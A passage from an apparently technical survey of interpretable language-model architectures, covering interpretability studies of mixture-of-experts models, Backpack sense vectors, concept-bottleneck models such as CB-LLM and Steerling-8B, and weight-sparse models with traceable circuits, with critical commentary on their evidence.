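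Sharing greatly reduces the number of weights. For example, a thousand separate 512 × 512 matrices have 262 million weights. If a thousand sublayers instead share one such matrix, and each has only its own 512 scaling factors for the matrix's columns, the total is less than 0.8 million. Each sublayer still has a full matrix, but these matrices can differ only in how their columns are scaled.

Because the method starts from a dense layer, that layer is the natural baseline, and the most direct measure of any drop in performance is how much the model's loss rises when the mixture replaces it. A close match would show that the sublayers reproduce the original computation, but not that each one has a nameable role. Gao and colleagues also warn that expanding the number of experts this far makes training prone to uneven routing, in which some experts are rarely active.

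### Tests of ordinary experts in 2026

Two 2026 studies of existing mixture-of-experts models reached different conclusions. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared the neurons of experts with those of dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of one to 64 neurons. If the classifier needs only one neuron, that neuron represents the concept cleanly.

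Single neurons in experts often had nearly perfect F1 scores, while those in dense models scored much lower. The gap narrowed when the classifier could use more neurons. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. OLMoE, with 1 billion active weights out of 7 billion, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

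However, the comparison probably favours experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already partly separated tokens with the concept from those without it. They balanced the two groups before routing. If they didn't rebalance them afterwards, a high F1 score could be partly an artefact of the imbalance. When 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept scores 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. They also reported the best expert in the best layer, and a mixture of experts has many more candidates than a dense model.

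Herbst and colleagues then interpreted whole experts. For each expert, they gave Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most to the residual stream and had it describe the expert's role in one sentence. The model then used this description to tell passages in which the expert was active from those in which it was inactive, with an F1 score above 0.8 for most experts. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues patent documents. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or individual tokens.

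Herbst and colleagues checked the descriptions by writing new test sentences for 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The control sentences are better evidence, because 80% of them didn't activate the expert at all, which shows that the descriptions predict routing. Herbst and colleagues measured the contributions with direct logit attribution and didn't remove experts to see whether the model's predictions changed.

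They also grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and compared the tokens that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. They found that experts differed from the average much more with 5,000 clusters, and took this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. But any two distributions generally differ more when the clusters are finer, because merging clusters can only hide differences, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

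In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, unrelated features rather than in one coherent domain. To explain an expert, they find the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router chooses it, and combine them into one description. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, these descriptions identified the tokens routed to an expert with about 65% higher accuracy than an earlier method based on token statistics. If they are right, experts are polysemantic in the way neurons can be, and the router's choice alone doesn't show which of an expert's features was present.

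The two results may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions on the passages where an expert contributed most, and an expert could have one theme in those passages and several others where it contributes less. Elhage and colleagues found the same weakness in their own measure for SoLU. Herbst and colleagues also don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. The clearest meanings may instead belong to sequences of experts across layers, as the title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) suggests.

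## Embeddings and the output layer

A redesign can also leave the Transformer's layers unchanged and restrict only the vector that reaches the output layer. Each prediction is then a sum of quantities a person can look up, such as fixed vectors for words or scores for named concepts. This makes the last step readable, but the layers that compute the weights or scores remain opaque.

### Fixed vectors for each word

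In an ordinary Transformer, every layer mixes a word's vector with its context, so editing that vector can have different effects in different sentences. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, separate the two. Their model gives each token 16 sense vectors, which are the same in every text, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all tokens so far:

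$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(o_i E^T)$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of the token at position $j$, and $E$ is the embedding matrix. The weights $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ are never negative and depend on the whole text so far. A small feed-forward network computes the sense vectors from each token's embedding alone, so after training software can store them in a table.

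Multiplying a sense vector by $E^T$ shows which tokens it makes more likely. These tokens are the same in every text, and the context only determines the vector's weight. One sense vector of "science" makes "fiction" more likely, another "replication" and another "settled". The same sense number often has a similar role for different words. Sense 3 promotes likely next words, such as "cutter" after "pizza", and sense 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty". The senses don't come from a dictionary, and nobody assigned them in advance.

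The weights come from a complete Transformer followed by one step that compares queries with keys. A Backpack is therefore like a single attention layer whose output–value side is fixed and readable, while a whole Transformer computes the query–key side. In the largest model, this Transformer has 124 million of the 170 million parameters.

Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with an ordinary Transformer the same size as the one inside it. They trained all the models on about 50 billion tokens of web text. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests knowledge of English grammar.

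| Weights, Transformer and Backpack | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 million | 34.4, 31.5 | 21.3%, 24.7% | 77.8%, 75.6% |
| 70 and 100 million | 24.5, 23.5 | 29.7%, 31.6% | 80.4%, 76.2% |
| 124 and 170 million | 20.2, 20.1 | 34.9%, 37.5% | 81.9%, 76.3% |

The Backpacks match or beat the baselines on perplexity, but they have 33–43% more weights. Their perplexity advantage shrinks from 8% at the smallest size to less than 1% at the largest, while the gap by which they trail on grammar grows from 2 to nearly 6 points. A larger Backpack might therefore fall behind an ordinary Transformer. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't train larger models and say it is uncertain whether the design would remain competitive.

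### Editing a gender stereotype

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns, including "nurse" and "CEO", favours the pronoun that fits the stereotype. Suppose that sense 10 of "nurse" raises the logit of "she" by 3 more than that of "he". If its weight in one sentence is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the difference between the two logits, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by 3.3. If its weight in another sentence is 0.1, it multiplies the odds by only 1.35. Setting the sense vector to zero removes exactly this factor in each sentence, because the network that computes the weights doesn't take the sense vectors as input.

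They tested the edit on prompts such as "My CEO said that", each with one profession noun. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by that of the less likely one. They then averaged these ratios, so a score of 1 means no bias. For the ordinary Transformer, they removed from the profession's embedding the direction that separates "he" from "she".

| Model and edit | Average ratio |
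|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each profession | 2.16 |

The best edit removes 65% of the bias above 1. The Backpack was also less biased than the Transformer before any edit, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong explanation for this. The remaining bias must come from other sense vectors, combined through weights that still depend on the profession noun, so an editor can't find it by reading sense 10.

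They also edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" to make them favour "HP" instead of "Apple". The model then wrote about the MacBook as an HP product, but the demonstration had only a few samples and no measured success rate.

The opaque weights matter most when meaning depends on how words combine. The sense vectors of "good" stay the same when "not" precedes the word, so the model can express the negation only by shifting weight towards other sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues consider whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable and answer, "No, but we believe no architecture is." They add that a list of top words shows only a small part of what a sense vector does, because the vector affects the logit of every token. Short word pieces are also hard to interpret because they often don't belong to any one word. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same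 formula to Chinese characters.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A Backpack learns its sense vectors first and people name them afterwards. A concept bottleneck starts with the names. In the original form, which Gao and colleagues trace to work by Koh and colleagues in 2020, a network $g$ turns the input into scores for a list of human concepts, and a predictor $f$ uses only those scores:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; \hat{c} = g(x) \;\rightarrow\; y = f(\hat{c})$$

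A classifier of restaurant reviews might score each review for "overpriced" and "friendly staff" and compute its rating from those scores. A user who thinks a score is wrong can correct it and see how the rating changes. But the classifier loses any relevant information the scores don't cover, which often lowers accuracy.

The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a language model has a concept "sport" and must choose between "he" and "she". Training could teach it to give texts about men a "sport" score of 0.90 and texts about women 0.95. Both scores look like confident detections of sport, but an output weight of 20 turns the 0.05 difference into a difference of 1 in a pronoun's logit. Guide Labs points out that an attribution to "sport" can then be numerically correct, because changing the score does change the pronoun,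 and still be misleading.

One remedy is to train the predictor on true concept labels of 0 and 1, so that it never learns to use information leaked through small differences between scores. This does not supply the information missing from the concept list, so many designs add a side channel of unlabelled numbers $z$, giving $y = f(\hat{c}, z)$. The model may then come to rely on $z$ instead of the concepts.

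### The side channel in CB-LLM

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built bottlenecks for classifying and generating text. ChatGPT proposed 208 to 476 concepts for each classification task, and a separate model scored how similar each training text was to each concept. The classifier, based on the pretrained model RoBERTa, learned to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer then chose the class.

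At first this classifier was between 1 and 5 points less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned one. A correction step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and nearly closed the gap. On Yelp reviews, for example, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 97.8%.

The correction sets a concept's target score to zero whenever ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true class. A negative review that praises the food therefore gets a target of zero for "amazing flavors". The scores partly encode the class label, a form of leakage that may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

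Sun and colleagues also switched off the concept "overpriced", which changed the model's predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as clearly implying high prices. The concept therefore mostly fits its name, though it may also have responded to other complaints.

For text generation, they added a concept layer and a side channel to Meta's Llama3-8B and fine-tuned it on four datasets. The concepts were the datasets' own labels, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. To keep these topics out of the side channel, they trained a linear classifier to guess the concept from it, while training the side channel to make the classifier's guesses uniform. The loss for the side channel is

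$$L_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives concept $k$. With two concepts, the loss is −0.33 for guesses of 0.9 and 0.1 and reaches its minimum of −0.69 when both are 0.5. The full training loss adds the error in predicting tokens, the error in predicting concepts, the classifier's own error and a penalty on large output weights for the concepts. The classifier is no longer needed once training ends.

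To test whether the concepts could control the output, Sun and colleagues set one concept's activation to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and had another classifier check whether the text matched the concept. They measured fluency by the perplexity that the original Llama3-8B assigned to the text.

| Dataset | Concepts | Steering success, without and with adversarial training | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | Perplexity, without and with adversarial training |
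|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 57%, 82% | 84.7 | 59.2, 116.2 |
| Yelp | 2 | 69%, 95% | 6.6 | 12.4, 13.0 |
| AG News | 4 | 52%, 85% | 12.5 | 17.9, 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 21%, 76% | 41.5 | 35.1, 37.6 |

Adversarial training makes the concepts better at controlling the generated text. Without it, control on SST2 succeeds only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Perplexity is nearly double the ordinary model's on Yelp and 46% higher on AG News, and most of the increase appears before adversarial training is added. Sun and colleagues still describe the text as similar in quality to the ordinary model's, because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of about 500.

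Successful steering also doesn't show that the concepts explain ordinary text. Four topic scores can't determine which of thousands of tokens comes next, so most of the information used to choose words must pass through the side channel. A user can see that the model is writing about sport, but not why it chose a particular word. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds that the approach relies on an outside language model to propose concepts and remains task-specific.

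CoCoMix, a training method that Tack and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder fitted to an existing language model rather than from a hand-picked list. The new model learns to predict these concepts and mixes a vector based on its predictions into its hidden states. The ordinary hidden states continue alongside this vector, so the output doesn't depend on the concepts alone. Gao and colleagues therefore class CoCoMix with the side-channel designs. Any errors in the sparse autoencoder's features also carry over to the concepts.

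### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion weights, uses a much larger list of concepts, which it learned during pretraining. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works on blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can attend to its own block and all earlier ones.

The concept module sits between the last Transformer layer and the output layer. From the final vector $h$ at a position, it computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 known concepts, which have names, and about 100,000 unknown concepts, which don't:

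$$k = \mathrm{sigmoid}(f(h)), \qquad u = \mathrm{sigmoid}(g(h))$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks. Every concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module multiplies each vector by its activation, adds up the results, and keeps whatever they fail to reproduce as a remainder $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

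The output layer receives $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$. If $W_y$ holds the output weights of token $y$, its logit is

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

This is direct logit attribution applied to concepts instead of heads and layers. Suppose a tiny model must predict the last word of "They sat on the river bank", its final vector is (3, 1), and the output weights for "bank" are (2, 1).

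| Part | Activation | Vector it adds | Contribution to the logit of "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "rivers", (2, 0) | 0.8 | (1.6, 0) | 3.2 |
| Known concept "banking", (1, 1) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Unknown concept, (0.5, 1) | 0.6 | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| Remainder | | (1.0, 0.3) | 2.3 |
| Sum | | (3, 1) | 7 |

### What the exact sum establishes

Guide Labs emphasises that this decomposition involves no approximation. But the sum is exact because of how the remainder is defined:

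$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

If the model had wrongly given "rivers" an activation of 0, the remainder would be (2.6, 0.3) and contribute 5.5, so the logit would still be 7. The logit would also be 7 if the concept had the wrong name. Similarly, the features of a sparse autoencoder and its reconstruction error add up to the original activation. When Steerling-8B runs without intervention, the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the module.

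Because the decomposition is exact, we can predict the effect of some edits. If we set "rivers" to 0 and hold the remainder at its old value, the logit of "bank" falls by exactly 3.2. If the software recomputes the remainder instead, the logit stays the same. Whether the decomposition is a good explanation depends on how small the remainder is and how well the names fit.

To measure the first of these, Guide Labs calculates the share of each logit that comes from concepts:

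$$\mathrm{share} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

In the example, this is 4.7/7, or 67%. For Steerling-8B, the average on held-out text is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the remainder. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a share of over 84%.

The 87.6% includes both known and unknown concepts, so the share from known concepts alone could be much lower. Because the share is calculated from absolute values, it can also look high when contributions cancel. If the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 10 and the remainder adds 2, the share is 91%, even though the whole net result comes from the remainder.

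The evidence on whether the model needs the remainder is mixed. According to the announcement, removing it from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the company found that training models of about 1 billion weights without a remainder worsened performance enough to justify keeping it. An earlier version of the design had no remainder. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, reported that the benchmark curves of models with and without this stricter module almost overlapped. That version was closer to a true bottleneck, though its unknown concepts could still carry anything that the named ones missed.

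### Training the concepts

Steerling-8B learns from four losses, which Guide Labs adds together with adjustable weights. The first is the ordinary error in predicting masked tokens.

The concept loss compares the known activations with labels for short passages. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the module first combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at all tokens $t$:

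$$p_c = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}), \qquad L_{\mathrm{concept}} = -\sum_c \big[y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\big]$$

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, $p_c$ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The label $y_c$ is 1 if the labelling system found the concept in the passage and 0 otherwise, so concepts it missed count as absent.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correct known concepts would leave over:

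$$L_{\mathrm{rec}} = \mathrm{mean}_t\,\big\|\hat{u}_t - (h_t - \hat{k}^{\mathrm{label}}_t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{k}^{\mathrm{label}}$ is the known part computed from the labels. So the unknown concepts are a learned approximation of a remainder, which is another reason not to count them as explained.

The independence loss discourages the unknown part from repeating the known part:

$$L_{\mathrm{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\,\big\|\Psi^T\Phi\big\|_F^2$$

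The matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the known and unknown parts for a batch of $B$ tokens, with their averages subtracted. Each vector has length $d$. The loss is zero when no number in one part is correlated with any number in the other, so it can't detect more complicated relationships.

Guide Labs also tried to reduce leakage by sometimes replacing the predicted known part with the one based on labels. The probability of a replacement fell from 100% to 50% during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, then to zero during a final stage of 150 billion tokens. Ending the replacements matches how people use the model, since new text has no labels, but it removes this protection against leakage. In the final stage, the company also limited each position to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, which shortens the explanations.

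### Where the names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model from the French company Mistral tagged each one. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. It grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity and discarded about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent.
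3. The same language model named and described the remaining clusters. Repeated merging of near-duplicates left the final list of over 33,000 concepts.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

The labels are noisy. A language model rated how relevant concepts were to their passages on a scale from 1 to 5. The original assignments averaged 3.50, and the smaller model's averaged 2.94. The company counts a score of 2 or higher as a success, which requires only that the concept be minimally present.

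Guide Labs tested whether people recognise the concepts by showing nine annotators lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. The annotators judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated how well several names fitted the list, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. These ratings suggest that the Atlas names describe the training labels well, but the study did not test the concepts inside Steerling-8B.

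Two other measurements concern the model itself. About 96% of the time, the model gives a passage that contains a concept a higher score than one that doesn't. The labelling system supplies the correct answers, so this partly measures how well the model imitates that system. Guide Labs also had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept's vector favours most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The company says its training objective doesn't directly reward such matches. However, the final stage of training included short phases that taught the model to produce typical words for a concept, which may have raised the score.

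### Scaling and benchmark results

Guide Labs' matched comparison of models with and without the module covers both next-token and diffusion models, each at four levels of computation. The company fitted power laws for how the lowest achievable loss $L^*$ and the best model size $P^*$ change with computation $C$:

$$L^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_L}, \qquad P^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_P}$$

| Model | $\alpha_L$ | Loss after ten times the computation | $\alpha_P$ | Estimated loss limit |
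|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 87% | 0.528 | 1.86 |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 85% | 0.621 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 89% | 0.632 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 85% | 0.503 | 1.94 |

The third column gives the new loss as a percentage of the old one. The last column gives the loss that a separate fit predicts for unlimited weights and data.

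Guide Labs concludes that the module imposes a small, fixed offset on scaling, which Ismail and colleagues had earlier called a "fixed tax". But in the results, the penalty shrinks as computation grows, because the models with concepts improve faster. Taken literally, the estimated limits imply that these models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

The company's explanation, that the module handicaps the smallest models, is more plausible. The list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the module makes up 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. The handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes their improvement look faster than it is. For the same reason, results from the small models can't show how much the module reduces performance in large ones.

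Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in these experiments. A fit to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, making perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. The share carried by concepts rose with computation in the small models, but it was 87.6% in Steerling-8B, below the predicted 91.9%. The known and unknown parts were less correlated than expected, which is what the company wants.

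According to the announcement, Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of open models trained with more computation, and on average it beats two 2023 models, LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, with less computation than they used. At the end of pretraining, the model scored only 29.8% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. The company blames a masking schedule that hid up to 80% of the tokens late in training. In a trial with better-balanced data and less masking, training on 10 billion more tokens raised the score to 41.6%.

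All these figures for Steerling-8B are Guide Labs' own measurements. The company has released the model's weights, so outside researchers can test the claims about benchmarks, concept shares and steering.

### The layers below the concepts

The concept module lets people trace the step from concepts to tokens. About 96% of Steerling-8B's weights lie elsewhere, mostly in ordinary attention and feed-forward layers. If the model writes "bank" because the concept "rivers" was active, the decomposition doesn't show how those layers activated that concept. It also doesn't show why they might activate "banking" in a text where they shouldn't. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

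Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, to connect concepts and outputs with the prompt. The method moves a prompt token's embedding in small steps from the mask's embedding to its real value and adds up the output's sensitivity at each step. Guide Labs argues that the mask is a fair starting point because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. However, the intermediate steps are blends of the mask and the token that don't occur in training.

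Steering relies heavily on the ordinary layers. To promote a concept, Guide Labs adds its vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards, and the layers above must carry the change to the output. The company tested this near the end of pretraining with 72 random concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it was written.

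| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting did, but it produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the company added their vectors. The model was not trained with these vectors added, so its layers had not learned to respond to them.

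Suppressing a concept at the output layer has a different difficulty. Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the logits of the tokens it favours but raises those of the tokens it opposes. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. It now lowers only the logits of the favoured tokens:

$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \max(0,\ e_c \cdot W_v)$$

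Here $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, $W_v$ holds the output weights of token $v$, and $s$ sets the strength.

To make the model respond to added vectors, Guide Labs inserted four steering phases into the final stage of training. These phases used about 400 million tokens, with labels showing which individual tokens express each concept. The company added a concept's vector at the labelled positions and trained the model both to activate the concept and to favour words typical of it. Control therefore depends on what the ordinary layers learn, as well as on the exact sum that the module provides.

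## Making most of the weights zero

Adding a concept module before the output layer doesn't make the layers below it easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI address those layers by training small GPT-2-style models in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a person can trace them one at a time. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. But the models take a lot of compute to train, and a replication in early 2026 found that the method for extracting circuits can return ones that the model doesn't use.

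### Why few connections might help

In an ordinary model, all the connections already exist, so spreading a feature over many neurons requires no extra ones. When the number of nonzero weights is limited, spreading a feature uses up more of them. If four neurons each read a feature from three numbers in the residual stream, they need twelve weights. A single neuron that reads it from one number needs only one, which leaves eleven for other purposes. Gao and colleagues expect the limit to discourage the model from distributing a concept over several numbers in the stream, which they call channels, or from using more neurons than it needs.

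The limit also makes the stream's coordinates less arbitrary. In the earlier rotation example, the weights (2, 0) became (1.2, 1.6) without changing the model's behaviour. But the rotated version has two nonzero weights instead of one, so under a fixed limit the two versions are no longer equally good.

### Training under the limit

Most of the models have 8 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, and process at most 256 tokens. The training data is Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. It includes 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code.

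At every training step, the optimisation algorithm first updates all the weights. The software then keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

If the updated weights are 0.9, −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 and $k$ is 2, training keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. The 0.6 weight starts the next step from zero, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the kept weights. Training keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

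Training works better when the limit tightens gradually, so the models start dense and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. The learning rate includes a factor that grows as this number falls. The procedure is also designed to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop responding. Gao and colleagues found that an older method, which penalises nonzero weights in the loss, did slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

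The activations are mildly sparse too, because most steps keep only the largest quarter of their outputs. The model has one dense part, a table that adjusts the logit of every token according to the token just before it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry concerns a single pair of tokens and is easy to read, and the table means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

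### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Others test whether it can tell a list from a dictionary, a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or a variable that holds a set from one that holds a string.

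For each task, researchers look for the smallest part of the model that still performs it, called a circuit. A circuit is made of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one number in an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

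Pruning learns an on–off switch for every node, which stays the same for all prompts and positions. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{task}} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

where the constant $c$ sets how strongly it favours small circuits. Switches have no slope for training to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth function. It stops at a target loss, usually 0.15, at which the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues tune the settings with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

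Gao and colleagues mean-ablate the nodes outside the circuit, which fixes each node's activation at its average over the training data. If a neuron averages 3 on ordinary code, later layers may rely on roughly that amount, so setting the neuron to zero could disturb them even if its variation between texts doesn't matter. Mean ablation removes the variation but keeps the average. Gao and colleagues also considered activation patching, but it can miss parts of the circuit that handle what its two prompts share. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would overlook the part of the circuit that copies the name.

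### Smaller circuits and weaker models

The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's for any given task loss. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the model depends on the circuit's nodes.

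Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of edges. As with sparse attention, part of the reduction in edges follows directly from removing connections, so the number of nodes is a stricter measure.

If the total number of weights stays the same, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowers the loss and also shrinks the circuits, because the model has more places to put the same number of connections and fewer of them per neuron. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, whose circuits averaged roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

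### Closing a string

A circuit with thousands of edges is still hard to read. Gao and colleagues therefore picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day of work on each, removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their interpretations.

The clearest circuit closes strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The embeddings of the two opening tokens, `("` and `('`, write to different channels.
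2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer turn these channels into two signals. One is positive for either quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
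4. The output layer raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The circuit needs both signals because the head must find the quotation mark whichever type it is. An example with invented numbers shows the third step. The text `print("hello world` is split into four tokens, and the query multiplies each key by 6.

| Token | Key: any mark | Value: type of mark | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
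| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.993 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| ` world` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The head outputs 0.993, which favours a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would be −1 and the output −0.993.

Treating the query as constant is a simplification, which Gao and colleagues tested on the whole training distribution. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so a constant reproduces most of the query's effect on the loss. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, so the other 32 could serve other purposes. The head's output stays close to its apparent meaning on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.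 But Gao and colleagues chose this example because it is unusually clean, and some other nodes in the circuit have more than one meaning.

### Counting brackets, and two predicted failures

Another task is to close a list with `]` or, if it is nested inside a second list, with `]]`. An attention head in an early layer uses a signal for opening brackets as its value. Its query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and outputs the average of this signal over the text. A later head then outputs a "nested" signal only if this average is high enough.

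This method should fail when an extra opening bracket before the list raises the average or a long list lowers it, because the average depends on everything in the text. The numbers below are invented and assume a threshold of 0.12.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
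| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Both failures occurred in the real model. When Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. The unpruned model closed long nested lists with only one bracket, and its errors tracked the fall in the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, but this doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism.

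These predictions are the best evidence that an extracted circuit describes the model. The circuit came from ordinary examples, and the tests used new inputs on which a plausible but wrong explanation would probably have led us to expect success. However, the explanation leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also take part. Gao and colleagues also had to rescale two activations to make up for parts they removed as redundant, and they warn that rescaling can hide superposition.

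The third circuit determines whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the name to the position where the code assigns the value, and a later head finds that position by matching the name and copies the type. An induction head relies on the same two steps. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though less than in dense models.

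### Computing with scattered zeros

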